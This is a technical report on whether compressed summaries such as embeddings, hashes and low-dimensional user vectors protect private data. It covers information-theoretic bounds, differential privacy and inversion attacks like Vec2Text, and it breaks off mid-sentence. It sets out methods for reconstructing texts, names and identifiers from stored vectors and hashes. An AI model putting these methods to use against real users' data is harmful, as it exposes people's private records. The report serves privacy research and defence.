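# Compression as a privacy mechanism: what low-dimensional summaries hide and what they reveal

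## What does it mean to protect data by compressing it?

Compression as a privacy mechanism means keeping or releasing a short list of numbers computed from private data instead of the data itself. For instance, a chat service might turn everything a user has typed into a vector of 64 numbers, store the vector to tailor later replies to that user, and delete the text. The argument for calling this private is that 64 numbers cannot hold a year of conversation, so many different conversations would have produced the same vector, and a thief who copies it cannot tell which one took place.

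Systems that compress user data this way exist, though their designers were mostly concerned with efficiency. *Latent Personal Memory* (2026) describes a method that represents each user's history as a compact matrix for a language model to use, with efficient computation and small storage among its aims. *POLAR* (2026), which introduces a statistical test for individual users' writing, cites other recent work that compresses user histories into low-dimensional vectors for the same purpose. Privacy is a further argument for compression, because a system that can work from the vector alone can delete the text. Whether this makes the user safer depends on what someone could still infer from the vector.

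### The sum of three ages

An encoder is a function, either a fixed formula or a trained neural network, that turns private data into a vector, called the summary. An embedding is a summary of one text, image or user that a neural network computes so that similar inputs get nearby vectors. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) uses "instance encoding" to mean transforming each record before sharing it, in the hope that the result stays useful but nobody can reverse it.

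Three people aged 35, 35 and 5 share a flat, and a form asks for the sum of their ages, so they write 75. Here the encoder is addition, the input is three whole numbers between 0 and 100, and the summary is one number. Addition is a many-to-one map, meaning that at least two different inputs give the same output. The preimage set of 75, which is all the inputs that produce it, contains 2,926 ordered triples, so 75 alone does not identify the true one. Some vendors describe this property in stronger terms. Samuelson (2026), in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, calls compressed vectors "structurally non-invertible", arguing in part that a continuous encoder with fewer outputs than inputs must be many-to-one.

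But attackers usually know something about the likely inputs before they see the summary. This knowledge is called the prior, and it can greatly reduce the number of possible inputs. An attacker who knows that the flat houses two adults of the same age and a child under ten can narrow the 2,926 candidates to five, and an attacker who knows the adults' ages can narrow them to one.

In information theory, entropy is the average uncertainty about an unknown value, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. If all the candidates are equally likely, the entropy is about 11.5 bits for 2,926 candidates and 2.3 bits for five. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which seeing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, for example how much seeing the sum reduces uncertainty about the ages.

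### Four things an attacker may want

Reconstruction means recovering the input from its summary, exactly or approximately. The many-to-one argument is a reason to doubt that reconstruction is possible, but an attacker may be satisfied with learning less about the input.

Attribute inference means learning one property of the input, such as a diagnosis, without recovering the rest. Suppose the ages of the three people in the flat add up to 12. The attacker cannot tell which of the 91 possible age triples is correct, but nobody is older than 12 in any of them, so the attacker learns that all three people are children.

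Membership inference means learning whether a given person's record was among the data summarised. Suppose the three people belong to a club whose members are all under 30 except Ann, who is 80. The ages of three people under 30 add up to at most 87, so a sum of 110 proves that Ann is one of the three, although the other two ages could still be any of 29 ordered pairs. Membership alone can be sensitive. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) point out in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on machine learning models, that finding a patient in a dataset about an infectious disease reveals the infection.

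Linkage means matching a summary to another record of the same person or document. If only one flat in a hospital's file has an age sum of 217, and only one flat in a council's file does, anyone with both files can match the hospital's diagnosis to the council's address without learning anyone's age. Learned vectors are easier to link than sums because two users rarely have the same vector. Ding, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Language Model Learning on Text Data Without User Identifiers*, studied phone apps that upload text with the user's name removed. They observe that a fixed user embedding attached to each upload "functions as a new user ID", so they have each phone draw a new embedding at random for each upload.

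A summary can reveal whether a row is in a table without revealing any single bit of that row, even when the data has no extreme values like those in the age examples. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Suppose a table has n rows of d random bits each, and its owner splits every row into pairs of bits and releases only whether the two bits in each pair differ. Each released bit leaves two equally likely possibilities for its pair, so every single bit of the table is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power cannot guess noticeably more than half of any row. Membership inference is trivial, however, because the attacker can compute the d/2 comparisons for a candidate row and look for them in the release. A row from the table always matches, while a random outsider matches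 with probability at most n/2^(d/2), which is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ for 1,000 rows of 128 bits. The mutual information between the release and the table is also high, at half the content of the table, although it is zero for any one bit of the table taken alone.

Salem and colleagues prove a general result that fits this example. An attacker who can infer membership can use that ability to attempt reconstruction, but the proven conversion divides the attacker's advantage by the number of possible records. With 2^128 possible rows, the remaining advantage is negligible. Evidence that reconstruction fails is therefore weak evidence about the other goals, and each needs its own test. *Privacy-Preserving EHR Transformation with Mathematical Guarantees* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tests a method of altering intensive care records with separate attacks for all four goals.

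### What the attacker has

Even in the bit-pair example, resistance to reconstruction depends on what else the attacker knows. Kaplan and colleagues consider an attacker who has a longer list of rows and knows that it includes the real ones. This attacker identifies the table by checking each row on the list against the release, although the encoder is unchanged.

A claim about privacy therefore needs a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is and what they have. For released summaries, it is sensible to assume a strong attacker. The attacker holds the summary, perhaps as the company that stores it, a partner that received it or a thief, and also knows the encoder. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020), an early study of attacks on text embeddings, distinguishes white-box access, where the attacker has the network's design and all its parameters, from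 black-box access, where they can only compute the vector for inputs they choose. Even black-box access lets an attacker produce as many pairs of text and vector as they like. The attacker also has other data, such as public text, partial records of the target and a good idea of what typical inputs look like. Hwang and colleagues even assume the attacker fully knows both the encoder and the prior. This report assumes this strong attacker unless a result depends on a weaker one.

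Some designs, such as Samuelson's, assume that outsiders never run the encoder. That assumption may hold for years, but the protection then depends partly on keeping the encoder secret, and one leaked file can end that protection.

An attack's success rate must also be compared with a baseline, the rate an attacker could achieve without the summary. If 90 per cent of users do not have a certain illness, an attacker who ignores the summary and always answers "healthy" is right 90 per cent of the time. Salem and colleagues therefore measure advantage, which is the attacker's success rate minus the baseline, divided by one minus the baseline. An attack that is right 95 per cent of the time in this population has an advantage of (0.95 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90), or one half. Salem and colleagues also warn that testing an attack on randomly drawn people measures average risk, and that the risk for unusual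 people can be much higher.

### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. It is a property of the procedure that produces a release, never of one particular output. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, state the usual form. A randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets x and y that differ in one person's entry, and for every set S of possible outputs,

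Pr(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(y) ∈ S) + δ

A(x) is the output of algorithm A on dataset x. It varies from run to run because A makes random choices, and Pr is the probability over those choices. S is any event an attacker might look for, such as "the published sum is above 100". Apart from δ, one person's data can change the probability of that event by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is epsilon. At ε = 0.1 this factor is about 1.105, so one person's data can make the event at most 10.5 per cent more likely, again apart from δ. At ε = 5 the factor is about 148, which is a weak guarantee.

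δ (delta) is a small additive slack, and it should be well below 1/n for a dataset of n people. Kasiviswanathan and Smith describe a procedure that picks one of the n people at random and publishes that person's full record. It satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, yet it exposes someone every time. The procedure would also satisfy a rule that only required the mutual information between the output and each person's record to be small, because mutual information is an average over outcomes and any given person is exposed in only one run out of n.

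Either a trusted curator or the people supplying the data can add the randomness. In the central model, the curator collects everyone's raw data and randomises only what is released. The curator can scale the noise to the sensitivity, which is the most that replacing one person's data can change the summary (100 for a sum of ages up to 100). The US standards agency NIST notes that this model needs the least noise but requires people to trust the curator, which they may have good reason not to do. In the local model, each person randomises their own data before sending it. *The Local Model*, a page from the differential privacy tools project OpenDP, explains that the guarantee then holds even if the curator is hostile.

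Coin flips are enough to achieve differential privacy in the local model. Before answering a yes-or-no question, each person flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully; on tails they flip again and say yes for heads, no for tails. People whose true answer is yes then say yes three times in four, and people whose true answer is no say yes one time in four. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, about 1.1, and δ = 0. Salem and colleagues quote a general upper bound of (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1) on the advantage of an attacker who must tell two neighbouring datasets apart. Here the bound is one half, which corresponds to being right three times in four, and an attacker reaches it by assuming the reported answer is true.

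None of this depends on what the attacker knows, because the inequality does not include the attacker's prior beliefs. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output multiplies the attacker's odds between two possible values of your record by the ratio of the output's probabilities under those values. With δ = 0 and everyone else's record fixed, that ratio is at most e^ε. Suppose an attacker knows everyone else's record and puts your chance of having some disease at 1 per cent. With e^ε = 3, the output can raise that to just under 3 per cent at most. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) collects several bounds of this kind for such a "strong adversary". Kasiviswanathan and Smith cover attackers with any prior beliefs. They compare what an attacker concludes from the real release with what the attacker would have concluded if a default value had replaced your record. For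 small ε, and δ small enough for the size of the dataset, the two conclusions are nearly the same.

The comparison does not cover one kind of harm. In Kasiviswanathan and Smith's example, an insurer reads a study linking smoking to lung disease and raises premiums for smokers. Alice, who smokes, pays more whether or not she took part in the study.

### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that no known attack succeeds is an experimental result, so it covers only the attacks that were tried. The search tool in *As We May Search* (2026) sends a vector of 384 numbers instead of the user's query, and the researchers could reconstruct none of the 708 sensitive entities in their test queries. Hwang and colleagues consider such evidence an unsound basis for calling an encoder private, because attackers have already broken several schemes that had passed the tests available at the time.

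"Reconstruction is provably inaccurate on average" is a theorem, so it covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. Suppose the three ages are independent draws from one distribution with a standard deviation of 20 years. Without the sum, the best possible guess at each age has a root-mean-square error of 20 years. With the sum, the best possible guess is a third of it, which reduces the error to 16.3 years (the square root of two thirds of 400). This is an average-case guarantee, meaning that the bound holds on average over inputs drawn from a stated distribution, but not for every person. If the three people in a flat are all 100, their ages add up to 300 and the attacker gets every age exactly right. The theorem also doesn't limit membership inference or linkage.

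Differential privacy is the claim that no individual's data changes the output much. The exact sum does not satisfy it, since replacing the child of 5 with a lodger of 95 moves the output from 75 to 165 with certainty. When ε and δ are small, differential privacy also limits membership inference and accurate reconstruction. Salem and colleagues prove that the converse fails, because a procedure can resist reconstruction and still let an attacker tell neighbouring datasets apart.

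Differential privacy would make a summary of one person much less useful. If a phone sends the service its owner's 64 numbers, the neighbouring datasets are any two possible owners, so two people with nothing in common would have to produce nearly the same distribution of vectors, and the service could hardly personalise anything with them. Hwang and colleagues cite a proof by Nicholas Carlini and others that instance encoding cannot provide both strong indistinguishability and usefulness, and they settle for bounding the reconstruction error instead.

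## When does a summary hold too little information to rebuild its source?

Nobody can reliably rebuild an input when there are far fewer possible summaries than plausible inputs. The sum of three whole-number ages from 0 to 100 takes one of 301 values, but there are 1,030,301 ordered triples of ages. An attacker who sees only the sum can guess one triple for each value, so any method of guessing identifies at most 301 triples correctly. If all triples are equally likely, the attacker succeeds with probability at most 301/1,030,301, or about one in 3,400.

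### The counting bound

The argument works for any encoder and any prior. Let X be the input and Z the summary, and suppose that Z fits in b bits, so that it can take at most 2^b values. The attacker's method is a function g that gives a guess g(z) for each possible summary z, and the attacker is right when X = g(Z). Adding up the cases gives

Pr(right) = Σ_z Pr(Z = z and X = g(z)) ≤ Σ_z Pr(X = g(z)) ≤ 2^b · max_x Pr(X = x)

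The first inequality holds because dropping the condition Z = z cannot make any term smaller. The second holds because no guess is more likely to be correct than the most likely input, and the sum has at most 2^b terms. The derivation does not depend on the attacker's computing power.

Without the summary, an attacker does best by guessing the most likely input, which succeeds with probability max_x Pr(X = x). A b-bit summary can multiply that probability by at most 2^b. *Fuzzy Extractors*, a paper on deriving cryptographic keys from fingerprints and other noisy data, proves the same bound in terms of min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely value. A summary with at most 2^b values lowers the input's min-entropy by at most b bits when the attacker's success rate is averaged over the possible summaries.

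The bound is useless if the prior is concentrated. If one in every 200 flats housed people of the same three ages, the bound for the age sum would be 301/200, which rules nothing out because it is above 1.

The factor of 2^b also limits attackers who only want an approximate answer. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) cites the "miracle" theorem, which extends the limit to any gain function, meaning any rule for scoring a guess against the truth. Suppose the attacker wins by guessing all three ages to within five years. One guess then covers up to 1,331 triples, so the baseline is 0.13 per cent, and multiplying by 301 gives a limit of 39 per cent. For a yes-or-no diagnosis that half the population has, the baseline is 50 per cent, so a single bit raises the limit to 100 per cent.

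### Remaining uncertainty and Fano's inequality

Counting outputs is awkward when the summary contains noise, because it may then take a huge number of values that carry little information about the input. Mutual information handles this case. Write H(X) for the entropy of the input, H(X|Z) for the average entropy that remains after the attacker sees the summary, and I(X;Z) for the mutual information. Then

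H(X|Z) = H(X) − I(X;Z)

The remaining uncertainty about the source is the initial uncertainty minus the information the summary reveals. Geoffrey Smith (2009) points out in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* that for an encoder without randomness, the information revealed, I(X;Z), equals H(Z), the entropy of the summary. A b-bit summary therefore reveals at most b bits on average.

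Fano's inequality turns the remaining uncertainty into an error rate. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it by imagining that someone corrects the attacker's guess. They first say whether the guess is right, which takes at most one bit. If it is wrong, which happens with probability P_e, they name the true input among the other N − 1 possibilities, which takes at most log₂(N − 1) bits. These two messages have to cover all the remaining uncertainty, so H(X|Z) ≤ 1 + P_e · log₂(N − 1), and therefore

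P_e ≥ (H(X|Z) − 1) / log₂(N − 1)

When all N inputs are equally likely, Fano's inequality has a slightly weaker but more convenient form, P_e ≥ 1 − (I(X;Z) + 1)/log₂ N. The attacker can only have a low error rate if the summary reveals nearly all of the log₂ N bits needed to identify the input. If a guess only has to be close, Scarlett and Cevher divide N by the largest number of inputs that can be close to a single guess.

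Fano's inequality can greatly understate how well a summary protects its source. In an example of Geoffrey Smith's, a program publishes the last five bits of a random 32-bit number. Fano's inequality guarantees an error rate of at least 81 per cent, but the attacker must guess the other 27 bits and so fails more than 99.999999 per cent of the time. The counting bound gives the exact success rate here, 2^5 · 2^−32 = 2^−27.

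The remaining entropy can also make a dangerous encoder look safe. Suppose a program receives a random 64-bit number and publishes all of it if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise publishes the number 1. On average this reveals only 8.2 of the 64 bits, yet one time in eight the attacker learns the whole number. A program that always publishes the last nine bits reveals more on average, but the attacker then guesses the whole number with probability only 2^−55. Smith uses a more general version of this pair to argue that mutual information is a poor measure of the risk that an attacker guesses a secret in one try. The counting bound does reflect this danger, because the first program has just over 2^61 possible outputs, which makes the bound on the attacker's success just over one in eight.

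### Two bit budgets

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. With a list of 32,000 tokens, identifying one takes about 15 bits, so a text of 32 tokens carries at most about 480 bits. Real sentences carry much less, because many tokens are easy to predict from the ones before. An embedding of 768 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 12,288 bits, over 25 times that maximum, so exact recovery is possible in principle. Calling the embedding a compressed form of the text is misleading, since it takes up more storage than the text. Only experiments can show whether an encoder uses this capacity to keep the wording, and the Vec2Text attack has rebuilt many texts of this length from ordinary embeddings.

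By contrast, the chat service that replaces a user's history with 64 numbers keeps too little information to rebuild a long history exactly. Suppose the history is 100,000 tokens long and carries about 3 bits per token, a typical rate when a good language model predicts novels. It contains about 300,000 bits, while 64 numbers at 32 bits each hold 2,048 bits, less than 1 per cent of that. If each possible history has a probability of around 2^−300,000, the counting bound puts the chance of recovering the exact history below 2^−297,000.

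This conclusion needs the assumption about individual probabilities, because an average of 300,000 bits is not enough to support it. With 32,000 possible tokens in each position, log₂ N is about 1.5 million, and Fano's inequality guarantees only that the error rate is at least 20 per cent. The same average could come from a population in which four users in five have completely predictable histories and the fifth types random tokens. Real users are not like that, but some are much more predictable than others. An attacker could easily guess the history of someone who only ever pasted in one famous poem, whatever the average for other users.

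A summary too small to rebuild the whole history can still hold its most sensitive parts. A yes-or-no diagnosis needs one bit, and a 16-digit card number needs about 53. At 3 bits per token, a 2,048-bit summary could hold a passage of around 680 tokens word for word. There would be no good reason to design an encoder that uses all its bits on one passage, but the bit count alone doesn't rule it out.

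### Why the number of dimensions proves nothing

Both budgets are measured in bits. A single number with unlimited precision can hold any amount of data, so an argument that counts only dimensions, such as "64 numbers cannot hold a year of conversation", is not valid. For example, alternating the digits of 0.1234… and 0.5678… gives 0.15263748…, and reading every other digit recovers both originals exactly (each number needs one agreed decimal form, since 0.4999… and 0.5 are equal). The same method works for a thousand numbers, or for a book with each letter written as digits.

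Samuelson's argument that a continuous encoder with fewer outputs than inputs must be many-to-one excludes this trick, since interleaving makes sudden jumps. For example, 0.4999 and 0.5000 are close together but start with different digits. However, his argument applies to inputs that can be any real numbers, and much private data is not like that. Ages are whole numbers, and a perfectly smooth encoder can pack three of them into one number:

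z = a + 101·b + 10,201·c

For the flat with ages 35, 35 and 5, z is 54,575. Dividing z by 10,201 gives 5 with remainder 3,570, and dividing 3,570 by 101 gives 35 with remainder 35, which recovers the three ages. Every triple of ages from 0 to 100 has its own value of z. Like the plain sum, this encoder is linear and turns three numbers into one, but its output can take 1,030,301 values instead of 301. Text is also discrete, so a continuous encoder can give every text up to a certain length its own vector.

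An argument that a summary holds too little information to rebuild its source is valid only if there is a limit on how many different summaries the attacker can tell apart. Finite precision sets such a limit directly. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has about 15 reliable decimal digits, so interleaving digits can fit five three-digit numbers into it, but not a thousand.

Noise has a similar effect even when the stored number has many digits, because the last digits then carry no information about the input. Claude Shannon's capacity formula shows that a number with independent Gaussian noise carries at most ½·log₂(1 + S/N) bits, where S and N are the variances of the signal and the noise. If the noise has a hundredth of the signal's standard deviation, the limit is about 6.6 bits per number, or 425 bits for a vector of 64. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* gives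 a formula that extends the counting bound to noisy encoders by replacing the factor 2^b with the sum, over all outputs, of the highest probability that any input gives to that output. In the coin-flip survey, that highest probability is ¾ for each of the two outputs, so the factor is 1.5. An attacker who starts with a 50 per cent chance of guessing correctly can therefore reach at most 75 per cent, the same limit that differential privacy gave.

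A smoothness condition limits how much a small change in the input can change the summary. This is useful when the attacker can read the summary only to limited accuracy, because the encoder can't magnify tiny differences between inputs into detectable ones. The attacker then can't recover fine detail but may still recover the input approximately. For linear projections, this reasoning gives explicit lower bounds on the attacker's error.

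### How much text fits in one vector

A real decoder may be able to use only a small part of a vector's capacity. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text existing language models can reproduce from one vector. They put a separate vector in front of each text and repeatedly adjusted it to make the model predict the text better, leaving the model itself unchanged. Each vector was tuned for up to 5,000 steps, which took 10 to 20 minutes for the larger models and longer texts.

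Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, correctly predicted at least 99 per cent of the tokens in texts of up to 1,568 tokens when given a vector of 4,096 numbers encoding the text and the correct preceding tokens. At 16 bits per number, the vector can hold 65,536 bits, enough for about 3,900 arbitrary tokens from Llama's vocabulary of 128,256.

Some of those 1,568 tokens would have been easy to predict without the vector, so Kuratov and colleagues also measured information gain. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits to encode, and the total for a text is its cross-entropy under the model. Information gain is the drop in this total when the model has the vector. For Llama-3.1-8B it was about 4,900 bits on books from Project Gutenberg, or 7 per cent of the vector's capacity.

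This limit depended on how unpredictable the text was. With random words instead of books, the longest text that could be reproduced fell by half to 792 tokens, but the information gain was still about 4,500 bits. Fan fiction published after the model's release gave nearly the same results as the old books, so the model was not just reproducing books from its training data. A text could be reproduced from the vector if its cross-entropy was below the model's limit. Above that limit, the vector reduced the cross-entropy by a roughly constant number of bits.

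| Text given to Llama-3.1-8B | Longest text, in tokens | Information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg books | 1,568 | 4,866 |
| Recent fan fiction | 1,568 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 4,541 |

Capacity also grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model, reconstructed 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from 16. A system that stores a user's history as a matrix can therefore hold more of that history with each added row.

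An attacker may fail to recover the text from a vector even when a model reconstructs it with 99 per cent accuracy given the correct preceding tokens. An attacker who holds only the vector doesn't have those tokens, so one early mistake can ruin everything after it. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found that the remaining errors were concentrated in the first two tokens. In one set of runs with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 99.1 per cent with the correct preceding tokens and 0.4 per cent when the model continued from its own output. An attacker who could guess the opening words might get past this problem.

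Tarasov and colleagues then lengthened each text one token at a time until they could no longer reconstruct it perfectly. Llama-3.1-8B still reproduced 1,438 tokens on average without help, with an information gain of 4,391 bits, or about 3 bits per token. Sastre and Rosá (2025) independently reached a similar result with shorter texts in *Memory Tokens*. Llama-3.1-8B rebuilt every text they tried, including 20 Spanish passages averaging 237 tokens, but the much older and smaller GPT-2 rebuilt none of those passages.

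These figures come from particular decoders and search methods, so the true capacity may be higher. Tarasov and colleagues raised the average for Llama-3.1-8B from 1,438 to 1,697 tokens just by changing how they searched for the vector. A better decoder may also rebuild a text that another cannot. When the researchers cut Qwen3-8B down to its first layer and briefly retrained it, the model could recover 119 tokens from a vector, compared with 625 for an eight-layer version and 774 for the full model.

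The experiments show that one vector can contain a page of text, but they measure capacity, not what an ordinary encoder keeps. The researchers had the text and spent minutes searching for a vector that would reproduce it, whereas an embedding model computes its vector in one pass and has usually been trained to place similar texts close together. Kuratov and colleagues report that encoders designed for lossless compression rarely shorten a text by more than a factor of ten, counting each vector as one token. Their own vectors were also poor embeddings, since repeated searches for the same text gave vectors scattered far apart. In Tarasov and colleagues' tests, adding such a vector lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a multiple-choice test of sentence completion from 62 to 41 per cent, even though the model could still read the original text. Someone building a service that tailors its replies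 would not choose vectors like these.

### When the attacker can list the inputs

A long summary of a short input is easy to reverse, even if nobody knows how to run the encoder backwards. Cryptographic hash functions are the standard example. They turn a string of any length into a fixed number of bits (160 for SHA-1), so infinitely many strings share each output. In 2012, Ed Felten of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explained why this does not make a hashed Social Security number anonymous. There are only a billion nine-digit numbers, so an attacker can hash them all and look for a match. He wrote that a laptop could do this in less time than it takes to fetch a cup of coffee, and that an attacker with a prepared index could look up any number immediately. By 2024, FTC staff put the time at seconds.

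A nine-digit number carries at most 30 bits of information, and the hash is several times longer than that. Almost certainly, no other nine-digit number has the same hash, although infinitely many other strings do. Shortening the hash would help up to a point. If a company kept only 16 bits of it, about 15,000 Social Security numbers would match each value. But an attacker who knew the last four digits would have only 100,000 candidates, and on average fewer than two wrong ones would match along with the right one.

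Names are even easier to list. *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018), written about plans at the Australian Bureau of Statistics, counts fewer than 400,000 surnames in Australia, which an attacker could hash in seconds. It explains that a hash is irreversible only if the input is chosen at random from a set too large to search. Email addresses have the same weakness, because large companies hold long lists of them. The FTC alleged that the online counselling service BetterHelp sent Facebook its users' hashed email addresses, knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing, and that Facebook learned this way who was seeking therapy.

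Any encoder without randomness is open to this attack if the attacker can run it and list the likely inputs. For embeddings, the list might contain the standard phrases of a medical report with different drugs and doses filled in. The attacker embeds each version and looks for the closest match. Mixing a secret key into a hash prevents the attack, as Felten noted in a reply to readers, but only while the key stays secret.

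### Rebuilding from a few measurements

Nobody can list every possible photograph of a face, but an attacker can use a model of what faces look like. The model can make up for missing measurements, just as knowing the two adults' ages let us work out the child's age from the sum.

Compressed sensing applies this idea to signals such as images and medical scans. It recovers a signal of n numbers from far fewer measurements, m, each a weighted sum of those numbers. Earlier methods mostly assumed the signal was sparse, meaning that nearly all its numbers are zero when it is written in a suitable form. Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, replaced this assumption with a generator, a neural network trained to turn k numbers into a realistic image, with k far below n.

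To rebuild an image from m measurements, Bora and colleagues start with k random numbers and use a generator to turn them into an image. They compute what the measurements of that image would be, then adjust the k numbers to bring these closer to the real measurements, repeating the process until the two sets nearly agree. They proved that roughly k·log L random measurements are enough for an accurate result, where L limits how fast the generator's output can change as its inputs change. In experiments, their method needed 5 to 10 times fewer measurements than Lasso, a standard method based on sparsity, for the same accuracy.

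A random projection of a photograph to a short vector is a set of weighted sums, so an attacker with a good image generator can try to recover the photograph through compressed sensing, using the generator as a prior. How short the vector must be to prevent recovery then depends on how much images can still vary under that prior, so the number of pixels is a poor guide. *Instance-Optimal Compressed Sensing via Posterior Sampling* (2021) extends the theory to general priors, including those that give every possible signal some probability. *Active Learning for Conditional Generative Compressed Sensing* (2026) studies generators that also use other information, which for an attacker could be the target's age or an old photograph.

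Bora and colleagues guarantee the quality of the result only relative to the best image that the generator can produce. If the generator was trained only on photographs of adults, it may be unable to produce a good match for a child's face, and the attacker can end up with a convincing picture of the wrong person. The attacker can't detect the mistake by checking the picture against the m measurements, because many different images share the same measurements.

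## Why can text and images often be rebuilt from a single embedding?

Training an encoder to place similar texts close together does not teach it to discard their wording. Developers typically train a text-search encoder on pairs that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. They adjust the encoder to move the two vectors in each pair closer together and the vectors of unrelated texts further apart. The encoder computes a passage's vector before anyone asks a question, so it helps to record any detail a question might mention, such as a name, date or place. This training does not penalise the encoder for keeping more detail than searches need.

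Two doctors' notes that differ only in the patient's surname will usually have slightly different embeddings. The difference may be too small to change any search result, but an attacker can use it if the stored numbers are precise enough. An ordinary embedding of a short text has more than enough capacity to encode such details.

Similarity training also makes it easier to improve a guess. A text that is nearly right usually has an embedding close to the stolen one, so an attacker can work towards the original step by step, without listing every possible sentence. This doesn't work with a hash of a Social Security number, because changing one digit changes the whole hash, and an attacker who is one digit off can't tell that the guess is close.

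### How Vec2Text rebuilds a text

In 2020, Song and Raghunathan recovered 50 to 70 per cent of a sentence's words from its embedding, but not their order. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) described an attack called Vec2Text that recovered many short texts word for word.

The attacker first trains a language model to turn vectors into text, using millions of public texts and their vectors. Given a stolen vector, this model writes a first guess. The attacker then runs the guess through the encoder to get its vector. A second model, the corrector, takes the guess, its vector, the stolen vector and the difference between the two vectors, and writes a new version. The attacker repeats these two steps up to 50 times. In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker keeps several candidate texts in each round and continues with those whose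 vectors are closest to the stolen one.

One example is a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name but gave his birth as 11 August 1974 in Erlangen. The second guess corrected the year, the third corrected the day and town, and the fourth added a missing comma, which made the match exact.

Morris and colleagues tested the attack on 32-token passages from Wikipedia, using vectors from GTR-base, an open encoder for text search. The first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction raised exact recovery to 40.6 per cent, and keeping several candidates raised it to 92.0 per cent. Most of this success depended on re-embedding each guess. In a separate test with one candidate per round, exact recovery was 52.0 per cent when the corrector received the vector of the latest guess and 4.2 per cent when it did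 not. Starting from random tokens instead of the first guess worked almost as well.

This attack could fail if very different texts had nearly the same vector, because matching the vector would not reveal the source text. Researchers had already shown that such collisions exist, but Morris and colleagues found no evidence that they hindered the attack. When a reconstruction's vector closely matched the target, its words rarely differed much from the original. Many strange strings may share a sentence's vector, but the attack only has to find the one that reads like human writing.

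The attack can also recover sensitive details from texts that it fails to rebuild exactly. Morris and colleagues tried it on 32-token extracts from a version of MIMIC-III, a database of clinical notes, in which fake names replace the removed ones. They recovered only 26 per cent of the extracts exactly, but 89 per cent of the full names. The attack's first guess alone recovered 11 per cent of the names.

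### Longer texts

Exact recovery falls quickly as texts get longer. For text-embedding-ada-002, an older OpenAI encoder, Morris and colleagues' attack exactly recovered 60.9 per cent of web passages of about 32 tokens, but only 8.0 per cent of passages averaging 81 tokens. Some of this fall is inevitable, because one wrong token spoils an exact match. If errors were independent, the result at 32 tokens would imply that the attack got 98.5 per cent of tokens right, and that accuracy would recover 28 per cent of passages at 81 tokens. The attack recovered only 8.0 per cent, so it must also have made more mistakes per token on the longer passages.

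The size of the vector does not explain this. An ada-002 vector has 1,536 numbers, which at 16 bits each can hold 24,576 bits, while 81 tokens need at most about 1,215 bits. The longer reconstructions were also often close, with 84 per cent of their tokens in common with the original, ignoring order.

Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated these experiments with the attack models that Morris and colleagues released. They recovered 94.0 per cent of the 32-token Wikipedia passages and 8.1 per cent of the 81-token web passages, close to the original results. They could not check the figure of 60.9 per cent because the model behind it was unavailable. The released model for texts of up to 128 tokens, which they used instead, recovered only 4.8 per cent of the 32-token passages.

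Each attack model did best on texts about as long as those it was trained on. A short text is therefore not necessarily easier to rebuild, and an attack may fail only because its model was trained on texts of a different length.

### Search needs less detail than the vector keeps

Seputis and Langerak also tested storing vectors less precisely with 8-bit quantisation, which rounds each number to one of about 255 evenly spaced values. On five public datasets, rounding lowered search quality by at most 0.005 on nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a system ranks its first ten results. It did far more damage to the reconstructions. Their BLEU scores, which measure how many short runs of words two texts share on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by between a quarter and two thirds.

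On one dataset, ArguAna, search quality stayed at 0.281 while the BLEU score of the reconstructed text fell from 59.1 to 19.0. Search only requires finding which texts are closest in meaning, which depends on large distances between embeddings, and rounding leaves most of these intact. Vec2Text also relies on much smaller differences, which rounding can erase. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary embeddings contain detail about their source that search does not use.

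This result is weaker evidence that rounding protects anyone. After rounding, the 768 numbers of a GTR-base vector can still hold 6,144 bits, nearly 13 times the most a 32-token text can contain. The attack models had also been trained only on unrounded vectors. Seputis and Langerak point out that an attacker who knows about the rounding could train new models to allow for it.

### What the attacker needs

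Vec2Text needs millions of texts paired with their vectors from the target's encoder, and it must run that encoder during the attack. These requirements are modest when anyone can use the encoder. Morris and colleagues calculated that embedding five million documents of 70 tokens each would have cost $35 at OpenAI's 2023 prices. Training their slowest model took about two days on four graphics processors.

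An attacker may not be able to run a company's private encoder, but may still obtain a few texts along with their vectors. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, designed an attack for this case. The attacker chooses an encoder of their own and trains a decoder for it on 150,000 public texts. They then use the leaked pairs to translate the target's vectors into their own vector space. If vᵢ is the stolen vector of leaked text i, and aᵢ is the vector that the attacker's encoder gives the same text, they look for the matrix W that minimises

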